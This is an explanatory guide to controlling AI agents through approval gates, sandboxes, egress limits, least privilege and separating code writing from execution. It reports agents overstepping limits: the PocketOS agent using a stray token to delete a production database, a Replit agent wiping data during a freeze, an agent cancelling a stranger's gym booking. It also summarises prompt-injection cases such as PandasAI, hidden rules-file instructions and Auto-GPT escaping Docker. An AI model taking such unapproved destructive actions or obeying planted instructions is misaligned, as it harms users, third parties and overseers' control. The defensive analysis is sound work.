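# Requiring approval for high-impact and irreversible AI agent actions, and separating code generation from code execution

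## What approval gates, sandboxes and egress controls do

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, with limited supervision between steps. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that, while a chatbot returns text for a person to read, an agent can also search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Some of those actions destroy data or send it where nobody can get it back. Engineers limit the damage by requiring a person or program to approve an action before it runs, confining running code to a sandbox, restricting where code can send data over the network, and giving the agent narrow credentials so that it has fewer powers to misuse. A database deletion at PocketOS, a small American software company, shows how these controls differ, because almost none of them restricted the agent.

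### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, Anysphere's coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When a login credential did not match, the agent searched for an API token (a string of characters that programs use as a password) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted his database, but it gave access to everything in the account.

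The agent used that token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

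Crane is the only source for the nature of the task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the nine seconds, which he described on X on 25 April in a post that the web host ETC Maryland reprinted. Railway confirmed the part that matters most for designing controls. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, its developer relations engineer, Abdelwahab, wrote that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API (the interface through which programs send it commands) carried out the deletion immediately. Crane later opened his rules file, the file with the token and Railway's record of the deletion on camera for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. This supports his account, though ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents and advertises it at the end of the article.

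Several accounts of the damage went out of date within days. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of the previous months. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that Railway had recovered it. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the data was restored about 30 minutes after they got in touch. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) is slightly more cautious, describing the recovery as "apparently in full". No outsider seems to have checked, but the two companies agree on the outcome despite having quarrelled in public.

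The rescue came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps offsite in case a data centre fails. PocketOS could not have counted on them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and it has refused other customers. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user called persone950 asked for help with a database deleted by mistake. Railway's support bot replied that the company does not recover data lost to user-initiated actions. In another thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, the bot told shkumbin that Railway reserves its platform-level tooling for catastrophic events.

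An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense in the system where it runs. By that definition, the deletion was irreversible when the agent requested it, regardless of what happened two days later. Railway has since changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, so the same request would now be reversible. A list of dangerous commands is therefore not enough to identify irreversible actions, because somebody has to know how the receiving system handles each command.

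### How an agent acts, and where a control can sit

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out, and the work proceeds in a loop:

1. The model reads the task, its instructions and the results so far, and emits a tool call, such as a command with its arguments.
2. The software around the model, which engineers often call a harness, runs the tool call, refuses it or holds it for review.
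3. If the harness runs it, the command takes effect wherever it reaches, whether on local files or on another company's servers.
4. The harness adds the output, or the refusal, to what the model reads next, and the model emits another tool call.

At PocketOS, the model wrote a one-line command that used curl, a standard program, to send a request to Railway. Software on PocketOS's side ran the command, and Railway's servers carried out the deletion.

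People can place a control at any of these steps, or before the loop begins, when they choose which tools and credentials the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness with controls at two of the steps. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. In "auto mode", a separate model judges the tool calls instead, except for file reads, edits inside the project and other calls that standing rules already allow. If that model blocks a call, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness stops the agent and escalates to a person. When a tool returns its output, another program scans it for planted instructions before the agent reads it, and attaches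 a warning if it finds something suspicious.

The service that receives an agent's request can also enforce a control, and at PocketOS it was the last place to do so. Railway's web dashboard gave people 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion, but the agent used an older part of the API that had no such delay. According to Abdelwahab, the API treated the request like one from any automated script and ran the command because both it and the token were valid. Railway could not have told from the request that a model had written it after misreading its task.

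An instruction in a prompt acts only at step 1, where it is part of the text the model reads and makes some tool calls less likely. The harness does not check tool calls against the instruction unless somebody has programmed it to, and the server at the other end never receives the instruction. Crane's own summary was "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

His rules file shows a second weakness: a written rule can fail because its wording misses a case, as well as because the model disregards it. The rule that the agent quoted back to him afterwards forbade destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. ServiceNow describes the file as prohibiting destructive commands in general, so the intention was clear enough. A software filter can have gaps too, but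 an engineer can find them by running the forbidden command and seeing whether it goes through, and the result will be the same each time.

A similar case had occurred nine months earlier, in July 2025, when the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a coding platform. The agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the system was in a declared "code and action freeze" and that he had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. If the freeze had revoked the agent's write access to the database, the deletion would have failed whatever the model output. Instructions are still worth writing, since an agent told to ask first will presumably ask more often, but they can't be the only protection for a production database.

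### What each control can and cannot stop

An approval gate is a point at which software holds an action until a reviewer, human or automated, allows or refuses it. It can stop a dangerous action only if the action passes through the gate and the reviewer recognises the danger. Reviewers become more likely to approve dangerous actions as repeated requests reduce their attention, a problem called approval fatigue. An action can also bypass the gate by taking another route. Railway's dashboard, for example, asked people to confirm before they deleted a project, but the agent did not use the dashboard. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. If confirming only means sending one more field with the request, the agent can supply that field too.

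A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and credentials running code can reach. It can stop code from damaging anything outside its boundary, but it cannot protect what is inside or what the code can reach through a credential or connection that someone has allowed in. A sandbox would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if it had hidden the file with the Railway token, but not if it had contained that file and allowed network access, because the deletion took place on Railway's machines. Anthropic concedes that each new capability needs configuring and that work requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

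Egress controls are rules that limit which outside destinations code can contact and what it can send. A control that checks only the destination can block requests to unapproved destinations, but it cannot distinguish harmful requests to an approved destination from harmless ones. For example, Railway's API uses GraphQL, a format in which every operation goes to the same web address and the body of the message specifies the operation. If a company had let its agent contact that address to deploy software, the order to delete a volume would also have gone through, unless the company's filter read the message body.

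Least privilege means giving an agent only the powers its task requires, and it has to cover every credential the agent can find. It can stop the agent from doing anything beyond those powers, but not from misusing them. When critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access, he answered, as Information Age reports, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is a fair description of what happened but a weak defence, because an agent that can read a disk in effect holds every password stored on it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes a comment in which Crane conceded as much, calling it "our mistake" to keep a production key on the company's computer.

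Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, down to a single project and environment, that PocketOS's token had the widest scope, and that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane was also asking for tokens that restrict what it can do. A token confined to staging should have kept the agent away from the production volume. But Crane needed a token for managing domains, and if he had needed it in production, nothing in Abdelwahab's list suggests that it would have been unable to delete storage there.

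### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic sorts the causes into four: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

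An agent can make an honest mistake by misjudging an action's blast radius, which is everything the action could damage if it went wrong. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reconstructs one such case, which a developer described in a since-deleted Reddit post. He said he had told a Claude Code agent to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone, but the file system did not keep the two separate. The test copy contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

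Such accidents still happen with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that only part of the data was recovered from backups.

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, to redirect what the agent does. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation". If the agent complies, the attacker gets the passwords, though the user never asked the agent to send them. In July 2026, researchers tricked a GitHub agent into leaking data from private code repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

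Anthropic calls a model misaligned when it pursues a goal of its own. Around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but it was judging its own models.

The PocketOS deletion looks like overeager behaviour combined with an honest mistake. The records support calling it overeager, since nobody told the agent to use a stray token or delete anything. The evidence for the mistake is weaker, consisting of the agent's statement, when Crane questioned it, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The press called this a confession. ServiceNow rightly warns that a model can produce a fluent explanation with no causal connection to what happened, and that people should ask for session logs instead.

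Anthropic argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That is true for a single tool call, but which control deserves the most trust depends on the cause. A human reviewer can easily share an honest mistake, and one who also believed that the volume belonged to staging would have approved its deletion. Planted text reaches the model through the same channel as the user's instructions and competes with them, so adding instructions is a poor defence against prompt injection, but egress control can still keep the data from leaving. A misaligned model would have a motive to make a harmful action look routine, which weakens any approval gate where the reviewer relies on the agent's own description of the action.

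## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Before an agent starts work, the people who run it have to decide which of its actions need a person's approval. Reviewers stop reading the requests if every action needs approval, but a mistaken deletion goes through unreviewed if none does. To decide, the team lists everything the agent can do, rates each action by the harm it could cause, and chooses one of five treatments: allow the action, allow it and notify someone, require approval, make it reversible, or remove the agent's ability to perform it.

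The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) contains joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend requiring a person's approval before any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. A person should also approve requests to delete logs or audit records, presumably because nobody can work out what an agent did once it has erased the record.

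The agencies advise that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs approval. An agent that mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one, as the one at PocketOS apparently did, will also misjudge whether to ask for approval.

Teams need to interpret parts of this advice before they can apply it. Network egress, read literally, covers every web search and software download, so requiring approval for all of it would produce constant requests. A more workable rule would require approval only for traffic that goes to unfamiliar destinations or carries sensitive data. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out many of the coding agents that companies already run. All of the agencies' advice is expert judgement, and they give no figures on how often requiring approval prevents losses.

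### Listing tools and credentials

The inventory starts with the tools that the harness offers the model. It should list each operation separately, because an "email" tool may read, draft, send and delete messages, and these operations carry very different risks. It should also cover every credential the agent can read, including stray ones like PocketOS's token, and record what each one permits at the service that issued it.

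Much of a first inventory should be removed. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a model's mistaken or manipulated output cause damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes. The tool may have functions the job doesn't need, the account the tool uses may have permissions the job doesn't need, or the agent may have so much autonomy that nobody checks a high-impact action before it happens.

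OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer has given it a mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker emails the user an instruction for the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The attack would fail if the tool could only read mail, if the login granted read-only access, or if the user had to press "send" on every message. Only the last safeguard needs the user's attention each time, which is a good reason to try the other two first.

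In August 2026 OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third in its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the new edition gives the same three causes and advises minimising tools, their functions and their permissions. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, said that expert opinion and the record of real incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity supports the project, so he is not neutral. By contrast, OWASP ranks prompt injection first even though it would not make the list on incident counts alone.

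OWASP also advises developers to avoid open-ended tools. If an application only needs to save its output, a tool that writes files is safer than one that runs any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). This works for an application with a fixed job, but a coding agent has to run tests, installers and its own scripts. Its owners usually can't remove the shell, so they must limit what its commands can access.

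Inventories also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and checks the permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. A team should repeat the inventory whenever it adds a tool, issues a credential or changes a service. It should also look for tools that somebody tried during development and forgot to disconnect, another of OWASP's examples.

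### Why a tool's label is weak evidence

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. The tools are offered by a program called a server, whose developer can label each one. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite things as well as add them. If the developer leaves both out, the default is to assume that the tool can make destructive changes. A harness can use these labels to run read-only tools freely and ask a person before running destructive ones.

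The server's developer writes the labels, and the protocol does not check them against what the tool does. An attacker could publish a spelling checker, label it read-only, and have it upload every document to a machine the attacker chooses. A harness that trusted the label would run the tool without asking for approval. The protocol's specification therefore requires software that connects to a server to treat the labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

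Accurate labels can mislead too. A label describes a whole tool, so a database tool that accepts any query has the same label whether the agent is reading a table or deleting it. A read-only tool can also leak data. Fetching a web page changes nothing on the user's computer, but the address the agent requests can contain a stolen password, which the website's owner then receives.

If an unknown server labels a tool as destructive, the team loses little by adding an approval prompt. A "harmless" label from such a server is not evidence that the tool is safe, so the team should rate the tool as if it had no label. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions that somebody regularly verifies. Listing the version matters because a server's owner can change what a tool does after a team has approved it.

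### Rating each action

With the inventory complete, the team can ask four questions about each action:

- How much damage could it do if it went wrong, counting everything in its blast radius?
- Can anyone undo it in the system where it runs, and at what cost?
- Does it affect people other than the user?
- Did the user ask for it, or has the agent added it as a means to something else?

The agencies' scheme covers impact, likelihood and reversibility, while *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) uses only impact and reversibility. An incident at an Australian gym shows what a team would miss by leaving out likelihood.

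In August 2026 ABC News reported on a man it called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. He was trying out OpenClaw, a popular agent program, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent booked him into a gym class months ahead of the permitted time, NDTV reports. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent sent a request to cancel the first person's reservation, which went through, and told Andrew that he was now third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not. It explained that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

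The agent's action lost a stranger their place in a queue for a gym class. The impact looks trivial, but the agent had no way to reverse it, and nobody appears to have told the stranger. Andrew had only asked whether this was possible, and the agent found out by doing it.

The gym's software was also at fault. It checked whether a user was allowed to book a class or join a waiting list, but it let anyone cancel another person's place. The software's maker told ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond, so the details come from Andrew's side. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day by advising people to have a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users or outside services.

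A user's request does not make an action safe either. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has permission to write anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider is not among the staff allowed to delete logs. The fourth question should therefore include whether the person asking was authorized to take the action.

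### Reversibility depends on the system

Whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on the system that carries it out, as Railway's new 48-hour delay showed. In *GoEX*, an early paper on undoing agents' actions, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that this often depends on how much access a team has to the system. A team with full administrative access to a database or file system can arrange to undo changes. In an email service such as Gmail, the team can use only what the service offers or find a workaround, such as saving its own copy of each message before the agent deletes it.

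When a system has no undo, a team can often add one. Soft deletion hides a record but keeps its data for a set period, which gives no protection if the agent can also permanently delete the data. A snapshot is a copy of a system's state that software can take just before a risky change. Restoring it brings back the lost data but discards whatever customers have done since. Delayed execution holds a request for some hours or days so that a person can cancel it, but this works only if somebody notices the request in time. With drafts, the agent prepares an email or a post and a person sends it, so the draft also serves as an approval step.

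Patil and colleagues built a prototype around two ideas, "undo" and "damage confinement". They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to read code beforehand and predict what it will do. They propose letting the agent act first and having a person check afterwards, if that person can undo the action. If nobody can undo it, the software should limit the worst outcome instead, for example by allowing an agent to read email but not send it.

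For databases, the prototype offers two kinds of undo. One uses a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. The agent makes its changes inside the transaction, and the user inspects the result, then either commits the changes (makes them permanent) or rolls them back. The database guarantees that the rollback works, but this method is slower and other users may have to wait.

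The alternative is to apply the change at once and have the language model write a second command that reverses it. Nobody has to wait, but the undo works only if the model writes the right command. The prototype therefore tests both commands first on a small mock database, which the model also writes. For requests to web services, the prototype records which reversals worked so that it can reuse them, and Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. That seems reasonable for a calendar entry, but a company may not survive one failed reversal on its customer database. For such cases, developers can supply tested reversals in advance. Patil and colleagues report no trial of how often the model's reversals succeed.

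Undoing an action can restore data but can't make people forget what they have read. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, though someone may already have read it. They treat a sent email as irreversible, and the same reasoning applies to published posts and leaked personal data. For such actions, they suggest services offer a "dry run", which shows what a request would change without changing anything. If the gym's software had offered one, the agent could have answered Andrew's question without removing anybody from the list.

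A team may also discover too late that its method for undoing an action does not work. In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television competition *The Challenge* lost the finished edit of a whole season weeks before release. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The raw footage survived, but the makers have to edit the season again from the start. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the edit, but TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

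The dispute hardly affects the rating, because the backup would have failed no matter who deleted the files. A team should count an action as reversible only after it has restored real data from the backup, and it should keep the backup where the agent's credentials cannot reach it.

### Choosing a treatment

The table applies the ratings to an imaginary company whose agent writes code and answers customers.

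| Action | Damage if it goes wrong | Can the company undo it? | Who else does it affect? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's own files | Low, if they contain no passwords | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Allow |
| Create a new branch in the shared code | Low | Yes, by deleting the branch | Colleagues, slightly | Allow and notify |
| Close a customer's support ticket | Low to medium | Yes, if the system can reopen it | The customer | Make reversible |
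| Force-push (overwrite the shared history of the code) | Medium | Sometimes, from a colleague's copy | Colleagues who lose work | Require approval |
| Email a customer | Medium to high | No | The customer | Require approval, with a draft |
| Delete the production database | Very high | Only from a tested backup | Every customer | Remove the ability |
| Change its own permissions | Very high | Not reliably, because the agent may use them first | Potentially everyone | Remove the ability |

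The agencies say that nobody should let agents modify their own privileges, the action in the bottom row. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks for explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. Such lists are a useful starting point, but the company still has to check its own systems. For example, if its support software deletes closed tickets overnight, closing a ticket belongs further down the table.

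A team can also combine notification with approval. For example, it might let the agent soft-delete up to ten customer records and notify the account manager each time, but require approval for larger deletions. Notification works best for reversible actions, because the person notified can still undo them.

The harness needs to apply the resulting rules in a fixed order. Huang and Zhou recommend checking first for a rule that forbids the action, then for a rule that allows it, and sending everything else to a person. That way, a broad permission can't override a specific ban, and an action missing from the inventory reaches a reviewer. Reviewers will get extra prompts in the first weeks, until the team has written rules for the harmless actions it missed. Huang and Zhou also warn that coarse categories block safe work, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

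Rating actions one at a time can miss damage that builds up across many small actions. A $20 refund is harmless, but an agent that issues 1,000 overnight has spent $20,000 without any single refund looking suspicious. Huang and Zhou suggest capping spending and the number of requests. OWASP recommends limiting the rate of actions to give people more time to notice a problem before the damage becomes serious.

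### When a prompt is worth its cost

A rough calculation can help with the actions in the middle of the table. Let *p* be the chance that the action would cause harm if it went ahead, and *L* the loss from that harm. Let *r* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Let *c* be the loss from asking for approval, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the work lost when a reviewer refuses a harmless action.

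Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a prompt, the reviewer stops a share *r* of the harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but the team also pays *c*. Asking is worthwhile if the total with a prompt is lower than the total without one, which simplifies to:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

As an illustration, a risky force-push might have a 0.5% chance of destroying work worth $20,000, and each approval prompt might cost $1. If reviewers catch 13.6% of dangerous requests (the source is under "How well people catch dangerous actions"), the prompt prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.136 × $20,000 = $13.60. The prompt is therefore well worth $1, even though reviewers miss most dangerous requests.

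The exact value of *p* is unknown, but the decision doesn't depend on it. At this loss and catch rate, a $1 prompt breaks even when about one force-push in 2,700 would cause the damage. The team should still ask for approval even if the estimate of 0.5%, or one in 200, is more than ten times too high.

The loss has to include harm to other people. When the agent removed a stranger from the waiting list, Andrew lost nothing and moved up a place. If *L* covered only the user's own losses, an action like that would never require a prompt under the formula.

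The formula also treats each prompt separately, although prompts compete for the same reviewer's attention. Suppose a team considers adding prompts for file edits that have a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. Each prompt would prevent an expected $1.36 of loss, so it appears to be worth its $1 cost. But suppose the extra requests tire the reviewers and lower their catch rate by one percentage point, to 12.6%. Each edit prompt then has a net gain of only 26 cents. If the same reviewers also check deletions of production data, each with a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss, the lower catch rate adds $50 to the expected loss from each deletion. In a week with 100 edits and one deletion, the new prompts gain $26 on the edits and lose $50 on the deletion. A team should therefore leave out prompts that only just pass the test.

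The production deletion is also a case where approval alone is not enough. Without any control, the expected loss is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000 for each request. An approval prompt prevents $680 of that, which easily justifies its cost, but $4,320 remains. The next table compares the prompt with other treatments, excluding running costs. It assumes that a working backup would reduce the loss from $500,000 to $5,000, the cost of a few hours' disruption.

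| Treatment of a production deletion | Expected loss per request |
|---|---|
| No control | $5,000 |
| Approval only | $4,320 |
| A backup that fails one time in ten | $545 |
| The same backup, with approval | $471 |
| A backup that always works | $50 |
| The agent cannot delete production data | $0 by this route |

On these figures, even an unreliable backup is worth far more than an approval prompt. A reviewer would have to stop about 89% of the harmful deletions to match it. Testing the backup until it works reliably is worth a further $495 per request, compared with $74 for adding approval to the unreliable backup. If the agent rarely has a good reason to delete production data, the company can remove that ability and have an engineer make those few deletions by hand.

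## Separating the writing of code from its execution

An agent that cannot delete production data can still write a script that would. The script is harmless until it is run with enough access, whether by the agent, an engineer who trusts it or a scheduled job. If writing and running are separate steps, the agent can write any code and the team can check it before it runs.

### Why generated code is untrusted

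Anything a model reads during a task, including web pages, shared files and emails from strangers, can shape the code it writes. When an application runs that code, the code has the application's permissions. Someone with no account on a company's server may therefore be able to run commands there by getting the model to read the right text.

NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes this weakness in one of the company's analytics tools. The tool used PandasAI, a library that has a model write Python code to answer a question, such as which five countries have the highest sales. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find flaws, showed that a crafted question could make the model write code that ran commands of the attacker's choosing. PandasAI filtered out dangerous operations, but the team reached them through other libraries that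 the permitted libraries had loaded.

NVIDIA reported its findings in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released fixes the next month. In November NVIDIA showed the maintainers further ways around the filter. They have since added a sandbox and a check by a language model, and NVIDIA regards only the sandbox as a reliable boundary. This is a single library, but other filters face the same difficulty, because an attacker needs to find only one way of writing a harmful command that the filter doesn't recognise.

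An agent's summary of its code is no substitute for checking the code. In a demonstration reported by SC Media, Pillar Security researchers hid instructions in rules files, which developers share to steer coding assistants. The instructions used invisible characters, so a person opening the file would not see them. The assistants added an outside script to the files they generated and did not mention it in their replies.

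Generated code can also be unsafe when nobody has attacked the model. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, Zhao presented tests in which the best-performing coding agent produced working code for 57% of tasks but secure code for 11.8%, so nearly four in five of its working solutions had a security flaw. Hints about which flaws to avoid raised the secure share by about three percentage points. The underlying paper dates from December 2025, so newer agents may do better.

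### What OWASP recommends

On 9 December 2025, OWASP released a separate list of risks for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025). The fifth entry is "Unexpected Code Execution", which happens when agents generate or run unsafe code as part of a task (Sotiropoulos, *Agentic Security*, 2026).

Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, gives the example of Auto-GPT, an early agent program. During a routine task, it visited a web page where an attacker had written an instruction to download and run a script, and followed it. Auto-GPT was running inside Docker, software that isolates programs in containers, but configuration errors let the attacker's commands escape to the host machine. The example also shows why a sandbox needs testing.

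Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's guidelines for this entry, which tell developers to "separate code generation from execution with validation gates" and to require "human approval for elevated runs". An elevated run is presumably one with more access than the agent normally has, so OWASP is not asking for a person to approve every command. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly recommends human approval before running code that modifies data.

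The same guidelines recommend running generated code in sandboxes with limited network access and preventing agents from reaching production systems directly. They also recommend version control for the allowlist of commands that may run automatically, so that an agent or a hurried developer cannot add a command without leaving a record. More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to OWASP's list, but the guidelines Velida quotes include no measurements of how much each one helps.

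Some applications can avoid the problem by not generating code at all. Velida's agent answers questions about his health data using 12 fixed, read-only tools, and he would have to change and redeploy the program to add another. Microsoft makes the same argument for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents from predefined actions. Coding agents usually can't take this approach because they need a shell.

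### The case for two steps

An agent with access to a shell can write a command and run it in a single tool call. Splitting the call in two gives a team three advantages, but careless design can undo all of them.

A script does nothing until a program runs it, so it can safely wait an hour or a week for review, and the only drawback is the delay. A reviewer who is unsure can ask a colleague, and one who is asleep can answer later.

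Saving the code to a file also lets the reviewer examine exactly the text that will run later, whereas an agent that describes its plans in a conversation may do something different when it acts. However, if a script downloads and runs another program, whoever controls the download can change the script's behaviour after the review. The checks should reject such scripts, or require a specific version of the download and confirm that it is unaltered.

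Finally, the account that runs the code can be different from the one that wrote it. The agent's account might be able to save files but not connect to the production database, while a deployment program can connect but runs only approved files. An agent that has misread its task or obeyed planted instructions then cannot skip the review. This protection fails if the agent can find the deployment program's credential, as the agent at PocketOS found the Railway token.

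The value of separating the writing of code from its execution depends on what the team does between the two steps. Separation doesn't make the code itself safer, and a harmful script that passes every check will do the same damage as one nobody checked.

### A database migration, step by step

A database migration is a script that changes a database's structure or contents. Suppose an imaginary hotel booking company finds that some customers have two accounts with the same email address. An engineer asks an agent to write a migration that removes the duplicates and prevents new ones. The company could handle it as follows:

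1. The agent writes the migration in a sandbox that contains no production credentials. Its first version has two commands: one deletes the older account in each pair, and the other forbids two accounts from sharing an address.
2. A storage service saves the file where the agent can't edit it and calculates a fingerprint, a short string derived from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different fingerprint.
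3. A program checks the file automatically. It would reject commands that a migration should never need, such as creating a new administrator, and it flags the deletion for a person's approval.
4. Another program restores last night's backup into an isolated database, runs the migration there and counts the changes in every table. The migration deletes 312 accounts and 1,940 bookings.
5. The reviewer sees the lost bookings and refuses. The agent writes a second version that first moves the bookings to the account that will remain. The new file gets a new fingerprint and goes through steps 2 to 4 again. The preview now shows 312 accounts deleted, 1,940 bookings moved and none lost, so the reviewer approves it.
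6. A deployment program, which contains no language model, confirms that the file still matches the approved fingerprint. It obtains a credential that works only for this database and expires after 15 minutes. It then takes a snapshot and runs the migration inside a transaction.
7. Before committing the transaction, the program counts the bookings and rolls everything back if any have disappeared. After committing, it tests that customers can still log in, and it records what ran and whether the tests passed.

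The first version shows why reviewers need a preview as well as the code. Neither command mentioned bookings. An older database rule, written in a different file, deletes a customer's bookings whenever somebody deletes the account. An engineer who knew the database well might have remembered the rule, but most reviewers would have seen two short, sensible commands and approved them. A narrower credential might not have prevented the loss either, because the database applies such rules itself.

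The preview uses a backup that is a night old, so the live numbers will differ slightly. Step 7 therefore tests for lost bookings and not for exactly 312 deletions. The reviewer also can't judge from the counts whether the change is right. Two people who share an email address might each have an account, and merging the accounts would show each person the other's bookings. If deleting an account causes another service to email the customer, the reviewer won't see that in an isolated copy unless the copy records the attempt.

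The preview also runs unapproved code on real customer data, so the isolated database needs the same protection as any other sandbox. Otherwise, a malicious migration could steal the data during the preview, which is meant to catch such migrations.

Automatic checks are worth running first because they require no human attention. *AI Code Development Security Guardrails*, a checklist from the security firm Bishop Fox, calls for security scans and tests before anyone merges generated code. It also requires a documented exemption whenever somebody bypasses a check. Without that record, a team might not notice that its engineers skip the checks whenever they are busy.

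The approval should also expire. The software company Elastic warns that an approval without a deadline can remain valid after the evidence behind it is out of date. If the reviewer approved the migration on Monday and the program ran it on Friday, the preview would be four days old. A request that misses its deadline should fail and go through the preview again.

Most of this procedure is automatic, and only step 5 takes a reviewer's time. That is reasonable for a change to a production database, but it would be excessive for every command a coding agent runs.

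### Putting the gate at promotion

A coding agent writes a function, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, and it may do this hundreds of times in one task. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each of 300 runs, the approvals would take two and a half hours, and approval fatigue would set in long before the end. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing only for high-risk operations.

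Many developers have responded by turning approval off. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, they let agents run commands, install packages and push code automatically, with all of the developer's own permissions. Others approve broad categories in advance, which can have much the same effect. For example, a rule that allows any Python script lets the agent do anything Python can do. Claude Code drops rules that allow unrestricted shell access or any script in a general-purpose language when a user switches it to auto mode. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would bypass the model that judges tool calls. Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

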